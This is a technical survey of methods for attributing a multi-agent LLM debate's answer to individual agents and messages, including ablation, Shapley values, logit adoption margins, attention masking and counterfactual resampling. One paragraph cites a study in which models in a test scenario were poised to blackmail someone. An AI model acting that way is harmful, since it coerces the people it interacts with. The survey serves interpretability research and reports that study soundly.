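# Measuring what each agent contributes to a multi-agent debate: message ablation and Shapley values

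## How a debate produces an answer, and what it means to attribute that answer

In a multi-agent debate, several language models answer one question together. Each model, or agent, first answers alone. The agents then read one another's replies and revise their own for one or more further rounds. The group's answer is usually the one most agents hold at the end. Attributing that answer means working out how much a particular agent or message influenced it. Researchers mostly do this by changing something in the debate, running it again and seeing how the answer changes.

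### The protocol

Much of the later work follows the protocol in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), first released as a preprint in May 2023. The agents were copies of one model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments. The experimenter asks each copy the question separately, then pastes the other agents' replies, including their reasoning, into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. This step can repeat. The agents tended to converge, and when they did not, Du and colleagues took the majority answer. With three agents and two rounds (counting the opening answer as a round), accuracy on arithmetic problems was 81.8%, compared with 75.0% for a majority vote over independent answers and 67.0% for a single agent. The error margins on the first two figures are 2.3 and 3.9 points, so the advantage of debate over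 voting is uncertain.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) write the same procedure compactly in *Debate or Vote*. Agent $i$ gives a first answer $y_{i,0}$ to the question $x$. In round $t$ it receives $R_i^{(t)}$, the replies that it and its neighbours gave in round $t-1$, and produces $y_{i,t} = D(x; R_i^{(t)})$, where $D$ stands for one round of debate. After $T$ rounds a voting function turns the $N$ final answers into one. The first answers are round 0, so $T = 0$ is a vote without debate. All agents update at the same time, so no agent reads another's reply from the current round.

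In an invented case with the same numbering, agents A, B and C must work out how many minutes a train is moving if it leaves at 9:40, arrives at 13:15 and stands in a station for 25 minutes on the way. The right answer is 190.

| | Round 0 (alone) | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| B | 215 | 190 | 190 |
| C | 215 | 215 | 190 |
| Majority | 215 | 190 | 190 |

B and C initially fail to subtract the 25-minute stop. In round 1, B reads A's working, writes that the 25 minutes must be subtracted, and switches to A's answer of 190. C reads the same text and keeps its answer. In round 2, C sees that A and B both answer 190, writes that it has reviewed their solutions and agrees, and switches too. A's opening reply may therefore have influenced C both directly in round 1, though with no visible effect, and indirectly in round 2, through B's switch.

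### What an experimenter can change

The largest target for an intervention is a whole agent. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which the experimenter leaves one agent out from the start and has the others hold the debate again. A narrower target is one message, as when A takes part but nobody receives its round-0 reply. An even narrower target is one receiver's view of one message. B reads A's reply as A wrote it, while C, the receiver whose answer the experimenter observes, gets an altered copy or none. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) use this approach for much of *Who Convinced Whom?* They take the prompt that a single agent saw, alter a peer's reply in it, and measure how far the agent's preference moves toward the peer's answer.

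There are four things one can do to any of these targets:

- Remove it: delete the agent or message, or put neutral text in its place.
- Edit it: change part of a message and keep the rest, for instance by cutting the final answer and leaving the reasoning.
- Swap it: put in another model in the same role, or show the same text under another agent's name.
- Resample it: have the same agent write a new message from the same context, and continue the debate from there.

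Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that deletion measures the effect of an agent's presence, whereas resampling compares a message with others the agent could equally have written. Suppose agent A answers 190 nearly every time. Resampling its reply will show almost no effect, although deleting it might keep the group from reaching the right answer. Both results would be correct, because the two methods measure different things.

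Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, found a difference of this kind in teams working on a Minecraft planning task under a coordinating agent, a setting quite different from debate. Removing agents concentrated the attribution on a few of them, while replacing the model behind each agent and keeping its role spread the attribution almost evenly. They therefore treat an attribution score as relative to the intervention and the outcome measured, instead of looking for a universal importance score.

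### Contribution and influence

The contribution of an agent or message is the change it causes in a score of the group's answer, such as accuracy, and can be negative. Its influence is the change it causes in the other agents' answers or the group's answer, whether or not those answers improve.

Suppose a group answers ten yes-or-no questions. Without agent D, it gets the first five right and the last five wrong. With D, the group's answer flips on all ten, so the first five are wrong and the last five right. Accuracy is 50% either way, so D's contribution to accuracy is zero, even though its influence on the answers is as large as possible.

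Choi and colleagues argue that debate as a whole behaves rather like D. In their model an agent holds a weight on each possible answer, and every reply it reads adds one to the weight of the answer in that reply. Say that the agents start with identical weights, which add up to $W$, with a share $p$ on the correct answer. An agent now reads $n$ replies, each of them correct with probability $p$. Its expected share on the correct answer afterwards is

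$$\frac{pW + pn}{W + n} = p.$$

A single debate can drift toward the truth or away from it, but the average across debates doesn't change, which makes the process a martingale. One objection is that these agents count replies without weighing the arguments in them. Du and colleagues do report debates in which every agent starts out wrong and the group ends up right.

Still, the accuracies that Choi and colleagues measured do little to support the objection. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged 76.9% over seven benchmarks in a plain vote and 73.8% after two rounds of debate. Most of that gap comes from arithmetic, where debate cut accuracy from 99% to 76%. Over the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. Du and colleagues had reported that debate improved arithmetic with GPT-3.5, so whether debate helps or hurts evidently depends on the model and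 the set-up.

Batra and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,400 questions, 700 of which have no reference answer, including questions about moral trade-offs and public policy. On these 700, an experimenter can measure influence by observing whether an agent's position changes, but has no score to show whether the change is an improvement.

### Why the transcript does not settle it

Several explanations fit the transcript of the train debate. A may have persuaded B, and the two of them may then have persuaded C, as it appears. But B might have caught its own mistake on a second look, even without seeing the other replies, and C might have copied the majority without following the argument. When agents agree from the start, they may have reached the answer independently, or they may have made the same mistake because they are copies of one model.

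Agents' stated reasons are poor evidence on this point. In the worked example from Du and colleagues, two agents count the gems in a treasure chest. Agent 2 has the right total, 595, from the start. In the next round it writes that, having reviewed the other solutions, it agrees with "the second agent", though the example shows only Agent 2 itself with that total. Agent 1 moves from 225 to 560, which neither agent had proposed, and then to 595.

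Batra and colleagues tested the written reasons more systematically. They let agents read their peers' replies, then forced them to answer before they had written any reasoning of their own. On Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the answer changes in debate were already present at that point, so in most of those cases the agent probably chose its new answer before writing the argument for it. The figure was lower for the other two models they tried, at 52.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% for Gemma-4-E4B.

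To learn how often agents change their minds unprompted, the same researchers ran a reflection control, in which the same agents answered the same questions for the same number of turns without seeing each other's replies. In twelve-turn runs, at least one of the three agents changed its answer after the first turn in 20% of the Qwen groups, 33% of the Gemma groups and 86% of the Llama groups. Crediting each change in a Llama debate to the message before it would therefore greatly overstate the messages' influence.

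When the agents could see their peers' replies, the Llama figure fell to 30%, probably in part because the agents had already converged in the first exchange. This points to another difficulty, since influence can lead an agent to keep an answer it would otherwise have dropped, and a transcript doesn't show changes that were prevented.

### Why one rerun is not enough

Intervening gets around these problems only if the experimenter repeats the run, because models usually sample their output, so the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. Suppose that A, B and C together get the train question right in 80% of runs, and that B and C without A get it right in 50%. If the experimenter runs each version once, there is a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 probability that the full group is right and the pair wrong, which makes A look useful. There is a 0.5 probability that both are right or both are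 wrong, which makes A appear to have no effect, and a 0.1 probability that A looks harmful. Estimating the true difference of 0.3 requires averaging over many runs. With $m$ runs of each version, the standard error of the estimated difference is $\sqrt{0.41/m}$, which is about 0.14 at twenty runs and 0.06 at a hundred.

A large set of questions does not remove the problem. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) unintentionally shows this with a chain of agents that ranks candidate diagnoses for rare diseases. Some of the agents act only after the ranking is complete, so they cannot affect it. When these agents were removed one at a time, the score over 624 patients still changed by as much as 2.40 percentage points, because every rerun drew a new ranking from the model. Taken at face value, the 2.40-point change would mean that the agent that writes up the results makes the diagnoses worse.

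Setting the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero does not always make a model's output repeatable. The model behind the players in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of social-deduction games, can give different answers to the same prompt even at zero. The experimenters therefore replayed each saved point of a game twice without edits and compared the edited replays with these. Some noise remains even with sixteen continuations per message, many more than most budgets allow. When Chen and colleagues valued alternative messages in a two-agent chain from two separate sets of sixteen, the two rankings correlated at 0.73. Because of this randomness, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) defines the effect of a step as a shift in the distribution of outcomes, which a single changed outcome does not establish.

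### The value of a group, and what the numbers are for

All of this suggests attaching a number to each possible group of agents, averaged over questions and over chance. Call a subset $S$ of the agents a coalition. Its value $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the agents in $S$ take part. In the form that Lu and colleagues give it, slightly simplified,

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\xi}\left[\,G(\tau_{S,x,\xi})\,\right],$$

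where $x$ is a question drawn from the set of tasks, $\xi$ is the randomness in the models and their surroundings, $\tau_{S,x,\xi}$ is the full record of the run that results, and $G$ turns that record into a score. $G$ may be 1 for a correct group answer and 0 for a wrong one, but it may just as well count tokens. In a medical team that Lu and colleagues audited, some agents raised diagnostic accuracy and lowered the score for ethical behaviour, so the sign of an agent's contribution depended on the $G$ they chose.

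If the train question were the only one in the test, $v(\{A,B,C\})$ would be 0.8 and $v(\{B,C\})$ would be 0.5, so A's leave-one-out contribution would be the difference, 0.3. Three agents form eight coalitions, counting the empty one, and the Shapley value averages an agent's effect across them.

The definition doesn't specify what replaces the absent agents, so the experimenter must decide. Cui and colleagues let the remaining agents debate in a smaller group. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), a fixed baseline policy acts in place of each missing agent. This choice can change the result, because an agent that looks valuable when it is simply removed may look worthless when a competent substitute takes its place.

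These numbers can be used to find agents that are weak, redundant or harmful. Cui and colleagues ran debates on school mathematics between two copies of GPT-3.5 and one of Baichuan2-7B, a weaker model. The group's accuracy was 76.1% with the weaker agent and 81.5% without it, so that agent's contribution was −5.4 points. Each accuracy figure has a reported margin of nearly three points, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

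Attribution is also used in training. A team that learns by reinforcement receives one reward at the end of a run, and the training algorithm needs a rule for dividing it among the messages. Chen and colleagues calculated each message's share from resampled messages. A two-agent team trained with these shares scored 8.28 points higher on a set of mathematics problems than one trained with the stronger rival method.

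Attribution is also useful to anyone who relies on a debate's verdict, because three matching answers count as three pieces of evidence only if the agents could have erred independently. Batra and colleagues looked at questions on which the agents had at first disagreed. They estimated that after twelve rounds, three debating agents had the error-correcting power of 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model. The same agents in the reflection control had the power of 1.70 to 2.10 voters.

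## Removing, editing and swapping parts of a message

The narrowest of these interventions changes one part of a peer's message in one receiver's prompt and keeps everything else the same, including the question and the receiver's own earlier reply. Any shift in the receiver's answer then comes from that change. Only the receiver has to run again, so one saved debate can supply many comparisons.

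### The adoption margin

Recording only which answer the receiver gives would miss a message that brought it close to switching. Batra and colleagues therefore read the model's probabilities. They append the opening of the final-answer line to the prompt, so that the next token should be an option letter, and record how likely the model is to produce each letter. For a receiver that held answer $X$ and a peer that argued for $Y$, the adoption margin is

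$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X).$$

The margin is negative when the model favours its old answer, $X$, and positive when it favours the peer's answer, $Y$. It is measured in logits, and an increase of one logit multiplies the odds of $Y$ against $X$ by about 2.7.

In the train debate, with the question recast as multiple choice, agent C held 215 and A argued for 190. Suppose that without A's reply the model puts 60% on 215 and 20% on 190, so $m = \log(0.2/0.6) = -1.10$. With A's reply, it puts 45% on 215 and 35% on 190, so $m = -0.25$. The reply moved C 0.85 logits toward 190, but C still answers 215, so the transcript shows no effect.

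The log scale is particularly useful when a model is nearly certain, because large changes in log-odds then barely change the probability. If the log-odds fall from 7 to 5, the probability only drops from 99.9% to 99.3%. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had pairs of models debate opinion questions and measured the probability each model gave to the option it already held. After a peer's pushback, this probability stayed close to 1, rising by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B and falling by 1.3 for Inkling, another open model. Qian also had the models rate the text of their own earlier position on a seven-point scale. After pushback, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while Inkling's rarely changed.

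The margin can also mislead, because it ignores every answer except $X$ and $Y$. If a message halves C's probability for 215 and the lost half goes to a third answer, $m$ rises by 0.69 although C is no more likely to answer 190. Qian also cautions that such readings describe a model's next answer in a given context, which is a weaker claim than saying what the model believes.

### Answer and reasoning

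To find out which part of a message moves the receiver, Batra and colleagues prepared four versions of the text an agent receives in the first round of debate. The full version contains the peers' replies as written. The answer-only version keeps just the final-answer line of each reply, and the reasoning-only version cuts that line and keeps the rest. The no-peer version is the message from the reflection control, which contains no replies at all. The effect of a version $v$ is

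$$\Delta_v = m(v) - m(\text{no-peer}).$$

On Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning moved the margin more than twice as far as the bare answer did. The table gives the effects in logits, and the last column shows the reasoning's share of the two partial effects.

| Questions | Answer only | Reasoning only | Full message | Reasoning share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.59 | 1.31 | 1.95 | 69% |
| Values | 0.60 | 1.39 | 1.97 | 70% |
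| Knowledge | 1.01 | 1.93 | 2.86 | 66% |
| Safety | 0.25 | 0.66 | 1.23 | 72% |

The share was 60% on Gemma-4-E4B. On the values questions, the only group with figures for all three models, it ranged from 66% on Llama-3.1-8B to 70% on Qwen. The pull of a bare answer depended much more on the subject. On Qwen it was 2.1 logits for academic problems and zero for scenarios about deception.

These shares don't show which peer was responsible for an effect, because the experimenters altered all the peers' replies in a round at once. Part of what counts as reasoning is also probably the answer in another form, since cutting the final-answer line doesn't remove the answer from the working. A's working on the train problem, for example, would still end by subtracting 25 from 215.

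In one test from *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a stricter edit. They removed every stated answer and option letter from a correct and an incorrect rationale, and matched the two in length. They used two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B, and two sets of exam questions, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Redux (many subjects). For each model and question set, they drew 50 saved debates in which the opening replies included both right and wrong answers. They kept the question, the receiver and its first reply fixed and varied only the peer text. In all four combinations of model and question set, the receiver favoured the correct answer more strongly after the correct rationale than after the incorrect one, by 2.0 to 5.5 logits. Reasoning can evidently influence a receiver without a stated conclusion, though a good argument may still make its conclusion obvious.

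The same researchers compared the effect of a complete reply with that of simple endorsements. They showed the receiver one, two or three short messages that only backed the correct answer, and looked for the number that moved the margin as far as a real peer's correct reply had. The median reply moved the margin about as far as two endorsements on GPQA, and farther than three, the most they tried, on MMLU-Redux.

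### Effects that do not add up

If answer and reasoning worked separately, their two effects would sum to the effect of the full message. Batra and colleagues checked this with the residual

$$r = \Delta_{\text{answer}} + \Delta_{\text{reason}} - \Delta_{\text{full}}.$$

The interaction between the answer and the reasoning was −0.05 logits on Qwen, which is close to additive, although it was −0.31 on the safety questions alone. On Llama it was −0.69, so the two parts had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. On Gemma it was +0.43, as one would expect if the two parts overlap and each can partly substitute for the other.

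A non-zero residual means that a part's measured effect depends on whether the experimenter adds it to an empty message or deletes it from a full one. Adding the reasoning to nothing gives $\Delta_{\text{reason}}$. Deleting it from the full message gives

$$\Delta_{\text{full}} - \Delta_{\text{answer}} = \Delta_{\text{reason}} - r,$$

which is 0.69 logits more than the first figure on Llama and 0.43 less on Gemma. On Gemma the full message moved the margin by 5.23 logits. The effects of adding each part sum to 5.66, and the effects of deleting each part sum to 4.80. Averaging the two figures for each part produces credits that do sum to 5.23. This is the Shapley value, applied to the two parts of a message.

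Whole messages can overlap in the same way. If A and B send C the same correct argument, deleting either message may change very little, even though deleting both would leave C with the wrong answer. An experimenter who tested only single deletions would conclude that neither message mattered.

### The label on a message

In another experiment, Batra and colleagues kept the text of the replies the same but changed which agent appeared to have written them. Each agent's prompt contains its own previous reply, labelled as such, alongside those of its peers. They swapped the contents of the receiver's own slot and a disagreeing peer's slot. They also varied whether the receiver's slot came before or after the others, to separate the effect of the label from that of position.

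Labelling a text as the receiver's own shifted the margin toward that text by 0.75 logits on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma. The Gemma shift multiplies the odds by 3.7. Moving the slot changed the margin by at most about 0.03 logits. The exchange also puts the receiver's real reply under a peer's name, so the shift combines a gain for one text with a loss for the other.

An attribution score therefore applies to a text together with its label. Removing the agents' names before replaying a debate, or pasting a peer's reply into the wrong slot, may change a message's influence as much as editing its argument would. On Qwen, the label had a larger effect than a bare answer from the peers. Descriptions of a peer's status or past reliability also change the margin, which matters most when the peer is wrong.

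### Reading the answer before the receiver writes

The adoption margin is measured just after the receiver reads the message, before it writes any reasoning. Whether this is a good time to measure depends on how much the later reasoning changes the receiver's answer. When agents were forced to answer at this point in debate, 65.4% of Qwen's answer changes were already present, as were about half of those on Llama and Gemma. Under reflection the shares were lower, at 22.3% on Qwen, 35.4% on Llama and 12.6% on Gemma. Agents that kept their answer also gave it when forced to answer early 97–99% of the time, so forcing an early answer does not in itself produce random replies.

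For Qwen, Batra and colleagues also replaced the receiver's own reasoning with other text. Repeating "Let me work through this carefully" to a matching length left the difference between debate and reflection intact, at 47 points. Inserting reasoning the model had written for another question reduced the difference from 43 points to 4.6. They conclude that arbitrary text in the form of reasoning does not preserve the effect.

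Most of that reduction, however, came from the reflection runs. With another question's reasoning inserted, the share of debate changes already in place fell only to 52.6%, while the share under reflection rose to 48.0%. Irrelevant reasoning may itself make the receiver more likely to abandon its old answer. The test includes only agents that later switched, and many of the questions have two options, so an agent that abandons its old answer for any reason will often give the new one.

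These rates suggest that the adoption margin captures much of a message's effect on Qwen but less of its effect on Gemma. About half of Gemma's answer changes in debate appeared only while the agent was writing, after the point where the margin is available.

### Blocking attention to the message

An experimenter can also leave the prompt intact and apply an attention mask to stop the model from using part of it. Attention lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions. Llama has it in all 32 layers and Gemma in all 42, but Qwen has ordinary attention in only 8 of its 32 layers. The other 24 carry earlier text forward in a running internal state, which an attention mask cannot block.

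Batra and colleagues prevented every position after the disagreeing peers' messages from attending to them, in every layer that allows it. They then calculated the share of the messages' influence that this removed:

$$\text{removed} = \frac{m(\text{unmasked}) - m(\text{blocked})}{m(\text{unmasked}) - m(\text{filler})}.$$

Blocking removed 132% of the influence on Llama, 117% on Gemma and 80% on Qwen. These percentages are relative to the effect of replacing the messages with neutral filler of equal length.

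Values above 100% are possible because the model reads the filler too. Suppose the margin is 1.0 with the message, −0.5 with filler and −1.0 with attention blocked. Blocking then lowers the margin by 2.0 logits and filler lowers it by 1.5, which gives 2.0/1.5, or 133%. Batra and colleagues interpret such values as all of the influence.

That leaves about 20% of the influence on Qwen, which probably travels through the running state. Blocking an equally long stretch of the receiver's own earlier reply increased the measured peer effect, by 14% on Qwen and 20% on Gemma, so a general loss of context does not explain the results. A second test copied internal states between runs instead of using masks. It also found that information about a message's source stayed at its original position to a greater depth in Qwen than in the other two models. Still, Qwen is the only hybrid among the three,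 and it differs from the others in more than its layers.

The blocking test also shows that looking only at what the model attends to as it answers misses most of the peers' influence. When the experimenters blocked attention to the peers' messages from the final position alone, they removed roughly 20–30% of that influence. Most of it had passed through the positions in between, which had attended to the messages and carried the information forward.

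### What takes the message's place

Each of these effects is measured against a baseline that the experimenter has to choose. If the baseline is an empty slot, the difference includes the effects of receiving any message at all, such as a longer prompt and the presence of another agent. Neutral filler of equal length controls for length, but the same sentence repeated forty times doesn't resemble a real agent's message. A message written for another question reads like a genuine reply, so it may mislead the receiver.

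Zhao and colleagues compared several of these choices by showing the receiver three peer messages and letting it write a fresh answer. The middle column shows accuracy averaged over eight settings (two models, two question sets and two prompts). The last column shows accuracy in one of those settings, where the prompt told the model to verify its peers' answers.

| Peer text | Average | Qwen3-4B on GPQA |
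|---|---|---|
| Support for the correct answer | 66.3% | 46% |
| Neutral text | 31.3% | 32% |
| Support with the answer withheld | 30.5% | 34% |
| Reasoning from another question | 25.5% | 14% |

On average, the choice of baseline makes a modest difference. Correct support raises accuracy by 35 points over neutral text and by 41 over another question's reasoning. In the single setting, it raises accuracy by 14 points over one baseline and by 32 over the other. Each setting had only 50 questions, so the fall from 32% to 14% is a drop from 16 correct answers to 7. With a different prompt for the same model and questions, accuracy fell only to 28%, which suggests that some of the drop was due to chance or specific to the prompt.

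Uninformative text can have opposite effects on different models. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a receiver one peer message supporting a fixed wrong answer and varied how the message presented it. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when the message only stated it, 78.2% when the message also included generic text that did not solve the problem, and 87.0% when it contained a plausible wrong argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%. The wrong argument therefore raised adoption by 22.6 points over the bare answer and 8.8 points over generic text for GPT-4o, compared with 17.2 and 25.4 points for DeepSeek.

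The levels can't be taken as typical of debates, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The texts also differed in length by 100 tokens or more, so length may explain some of the differences.

Researchers who study models by removing parts of an input or a network have the same difficulty. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found that inputs with pieces removed or replaced were unlike the data that text classifiers are ordinarily trained on, whichever replacement was used. The classifiers handled such inputs much better after training on them. Modern debating models were trained on far more varied text, so the problem may be milder for them. A network component can be removed by setting its output to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that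 zero is an arbitrary value for the model. Alternatives include using the component's average output or its output on a different input.

*Compared to What?* (2026) recommends judging the effect of a prompt edit against the effects of paraphrases that change about as much text. In a debate, the experimenter could reword A's reply several times without altering its argument and record how far C's margin moves each time. Reading probabilities avoids the noise of sampling a single answer, but a model may still react to wording. If a deletion moves the margin no further than a paraphrase does, it is weak evidence that the deleted content mattered.

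### From one receiver to the group's vote

A shift in the margin affects the group only if the receiver writes a different answer and that answer changes the vote. Even a large shift may not change the written answer. On MMLU-Redux, Zhao and colleagues compared three messages supporting the correct answer with three supporting a wrong one. With the verification prompt, the margin in favour of the correct answer differed between the two conditions by 11.8 logits on Qwen3-4B and 5.5 on OLMo3-7B. Yet when the models wrote out their answers, support for the correct answer raised accuracy over neutral text by only 4 points on Qwen3-4B, compared with 58 on OLMo3-7B. Comparing logit shifts is therefore a poor way to predict which of two models' written answers a message will affect more.

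For the second step, suppose three agents choose between a right and a wrong answer, and only one of them reads the message in the final round. Its answer decides the vote only when the other two disagree. If each of those two is right with probability $q$, independently of the other, they disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. A message that raises the receiver's chance of being right by $\delta$ then raises the group's by

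$$2q(1-q)\,\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.3$, the group gains 12.6 points when $q = 0.7$ and 5.4 points when $q = 0.9$. Agents that have already debated tend to be right or wrong together, so they split less often and the gain is even smaller. In the train debate, B's switch in round 1 changes the majority answer from 215 to 190, but C's switch in round 2 doesn't change it, however strongly the messages affected C.

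Hao and colleagues saw effects cancel in this way on a large scale. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice benchmark. On the 1,040 questions in their analysis where the agents at first disagreed, individual accuracy was 42.17% after the agents reconsidered alone and 45.87% after they read one another's reasoning, a difference of about 190 correct answers out of 5,200. Majority-vote accuracy over the full set of questions was 77.35% in both conditions, because peer reasoning corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

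That experiment had a single round of exchange. In a longer debate, the other agents also read the receiver's next reply. A message that barely shifts C's answer may still lead C to mention the 25-minute stop, and B may change its answer after reading that. Another message may shift C's answer a lot, yet the group may settle on the answer it would have reached without the message. To measure either outcome, the experimenter has to continue the debate after the change.

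## Resampling a message and continuing the debate

Pasting a new message into the old transcript would produce a debate that never took place, because the later replies were responses to the original message.

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, stopped recorded runs of agents that fix software bugs 30% or 70% of the way through and had a different model finish them. The new model's commands differed from the recorded ones by 61–94%, measured by edit distance. After an early switch, about three quarters of the runs diverged from the record at the next command, compared with 6% or 35%, depending on the model, when the original model continued. Replacing a model is a larger change than replacing one message, but in both cases the experimenter has to regenerate the later steps.

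### Drawing alternatives and running them to the end

Chen and colleagues do this with a method they call C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. It has four steps:

1. Record a run, including the exact prompt behind each message.
2. Go back to one message and have the same agent write $n$ alternatives from the same prompt.
3. Put each alternative in place and let the later agents finish the run. Repeat this $c$ times per alternative, scoring the final answer each time.
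4. Compare each alternative's mean score with the mean of the others.

If $G_{j,m}$ is the score of the $m$-th run continued from alternative $j$, the estimated value of that alternative and its credit are

$$\hat{Q}_j = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{m=1}^{c} G_{j,m}, \qquad \hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\hat{Q}_k.$$

The subtracted term is the baseline. It leaves out alternative $j$ because including it would shrink every credit, by a quarter when $n = 4$. If some alternatives get more continuations than others, the baseline gives them more weight.

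In the train debate, suppose B and C have both opened with 215, and the experimenter samples four opening replies from A and continues the debate four times from each.

| A's opening reply | Correct group answers | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 190, with the stop explained | 4 of 4 | +0.58 |
| 190, with partial working | 3 of 4 | +0.25 |
| 190, with no working | 2 of 4 | −0.08 |
| 215 | 0 of 4 | −0.75 |

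The bare 190 is correct but gets a slightly negative credit, because A's other replies did better on average.

To credit the message that A actually sent, the experimenter can include it among the four, but it needs fresh continuations like the rest. Using its recorded outcome can put the blame on the wrong message. Suppose a debate failed only because of an unlucky reply in the last round. Redrawing any earlier message also redraws that reply, so the group now often succeeds, and a harmless opening message looks like the cause of the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* compares reruns with the recorded outcome and handles this problem by picking the latest step at which redrawing still changes the result. C3 avoids it because the last reply is left to chance under every alternative.

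Some evidence supports drawing the alternatives from the agent itself instead of writing them by hand. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone in a test scenario. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other runs or models barely changed the blackmail rate, while sentences the model itself produced at that point changed it much more. However, these were single models, and the inserted text appeared to be their own reasoning. In a debate, an agent reads messages presented as coming from others, so it may be less likely to ignore text unlike its own.

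The same researchers found that a model often restates an idea after an experimenter removes it. In a debate, another agent can restate it. If A's new reply omits the 25-minute stop, B may notice the stop in round 1, and the group still answers 190. A's original message then gets little credit even though the group needed the argument in it.

### What deletion measures instead

Deleting A's message gives the later agents a prompt they would hardly ever see in a normal debate. Chen and colleagues make this precise in their first proposition. Let $P$ be the distribution of what a later agent reads when A writes as usual, and $P_\varnothing$ the distribution when A's message is deleted. If the later agent reads A's message word for word, the total variation distance between the two, which runs from 0 to 1, satisfies

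$$\mathrm{TV}(P, P_\varnothing) \geq 1 - \pi(\varnothing),$$

where $\pi(\varnothing)$ is the probability that A would have written an empty message anyway. That is close to zero for most agents, so the distance is close to 1. The resulting shift in the expected score is at most this distance times the range of expected scores across the prompts that the later agent might read. It may be zero, but extra runs don't reduce it.

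Chen and colleagues call the shift a bias, which is fair if the aim is to value what A said. Let $Q_j$ be the true expected score after message $j$, $V$ its average over the messages A might write, and $v_\varnothing$ the expected score after deletion. Then

$$Q_j - v_\varnothing = (Q_j - V) + (V - v_\varnothing).$$

C3 estimates the first bracket. The second bracket is the value of having A speak at all. It is the same for all of A's possible messages, so deletion and resampling rank them in the same order. But it differs between agents and between rounds, so deletion distorts any comparison of one agent's message with another's.

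If the group in the train example gets the right answer in 25% of runs without A's opening reply, deletion gives the bare 190 a credit of 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25, while resampling gives it −0.08. The reply was better than no reply but slightly worse than what A usually writes.

Chen and colleagues measured the presence term by deleting the first message in a three-agent chain on 150 mathematics questions. On 52 questions where the choice of message strongly affected the final answer and also appeared to affect its correctness, the term averaged only +0.02, but the middle half of the values ran from −0.08 to +0.19. Some of that spread is sampling noise, since each value rests on a limited number of runs. Replacing the message with a fixed placeholder instead of deleting it did not detectably change the result.

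### Choosing between the two

Deleting a message is the right test when the message already exists and the decision is whether to pass it on. In *Wrong but Useful*, Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave a model five saved solutions to each problem and asked it for a final answer. For one problem about rolling metal, all five solutions were wrong, but one that answered 1.73 mm contained a formula that gives the correct 7.00 mm. The model was right in 13 of 40 runs with that solution and in none of 20 without it. When they deleted a different wrong solution, the model was right in 19 of 20 runs.

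They chose that example after seeing the results. In a planned test with fresh runs on Gemma, 34 of 73 wrong solutions that had earlier looked helpful passed again, compared with at most 11 to 21 expected by chance. Without one of the five benchmarks, the result no longer clears the strictest of these bounds. Redrawing the solutions would have been irrelevant, because the reader had to work with the five solutions it was given.

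Resampling suits training, which aims to make an agent's better messages more likely. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that measuring credit against a resampled message leaves the expected training update unchanged. For deletion, they can guarantee this only when the experimenter removes one agent and keeps all the others. Deletion also makes no sense in a pipeline that stops working when an agent is missing.

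Deletion and resampling can give an agent very different credits. In one of Ben-Gal and Tong's examples, a router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. Agent 1 is right and agent 2 is wrong, so deleting agent 1 lowers the expected score from 0.8 to 0. If we also assume that agent 1 would be right in 90% of redraws and that the router's odds stay fixed, redrawing its answer lowers the expected score only to 0.72, a credit of 0.08. A designer deciding whether to keep agent 1 needs the deletion credit of 0.8, while a training algorithm can use the resampling credit of 0.08.

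### What the record has to contain

C3 is exact when, for every message the experimenter might insert, the later messages and the score have the same distribution whether the experimenter restores the record or the complete state of the system. Everything that affects the later agents must therefore be in the record, or the experimenter must redraw it from its original distribution. If the alternatives are also independent draws and the number of continuations is fixed in advance, the credits are unbiased. "Exact" here means correct on average, so a single estimate can still be far off.

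A debate like the one in Du and colleagues meets this condition, because each prompt consists of the question and the recorded replies. A debate doesn't meet it if an agent carries unsaved private notes or hidden reasoning from one round to the next. Web searches and shared files cause similar problems. Gonuguntla had to rebuild the software environment by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container, and found that 99.99% of 11,702 commands returned the same status code as before.

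Agreement among restored copies does not show that a saved state is complete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools fail at random and no language model is involved. The copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved file omitted the position in the random number sequence, so every copy restarted the sequence from the beginning. Restoring the position removed all the differences.

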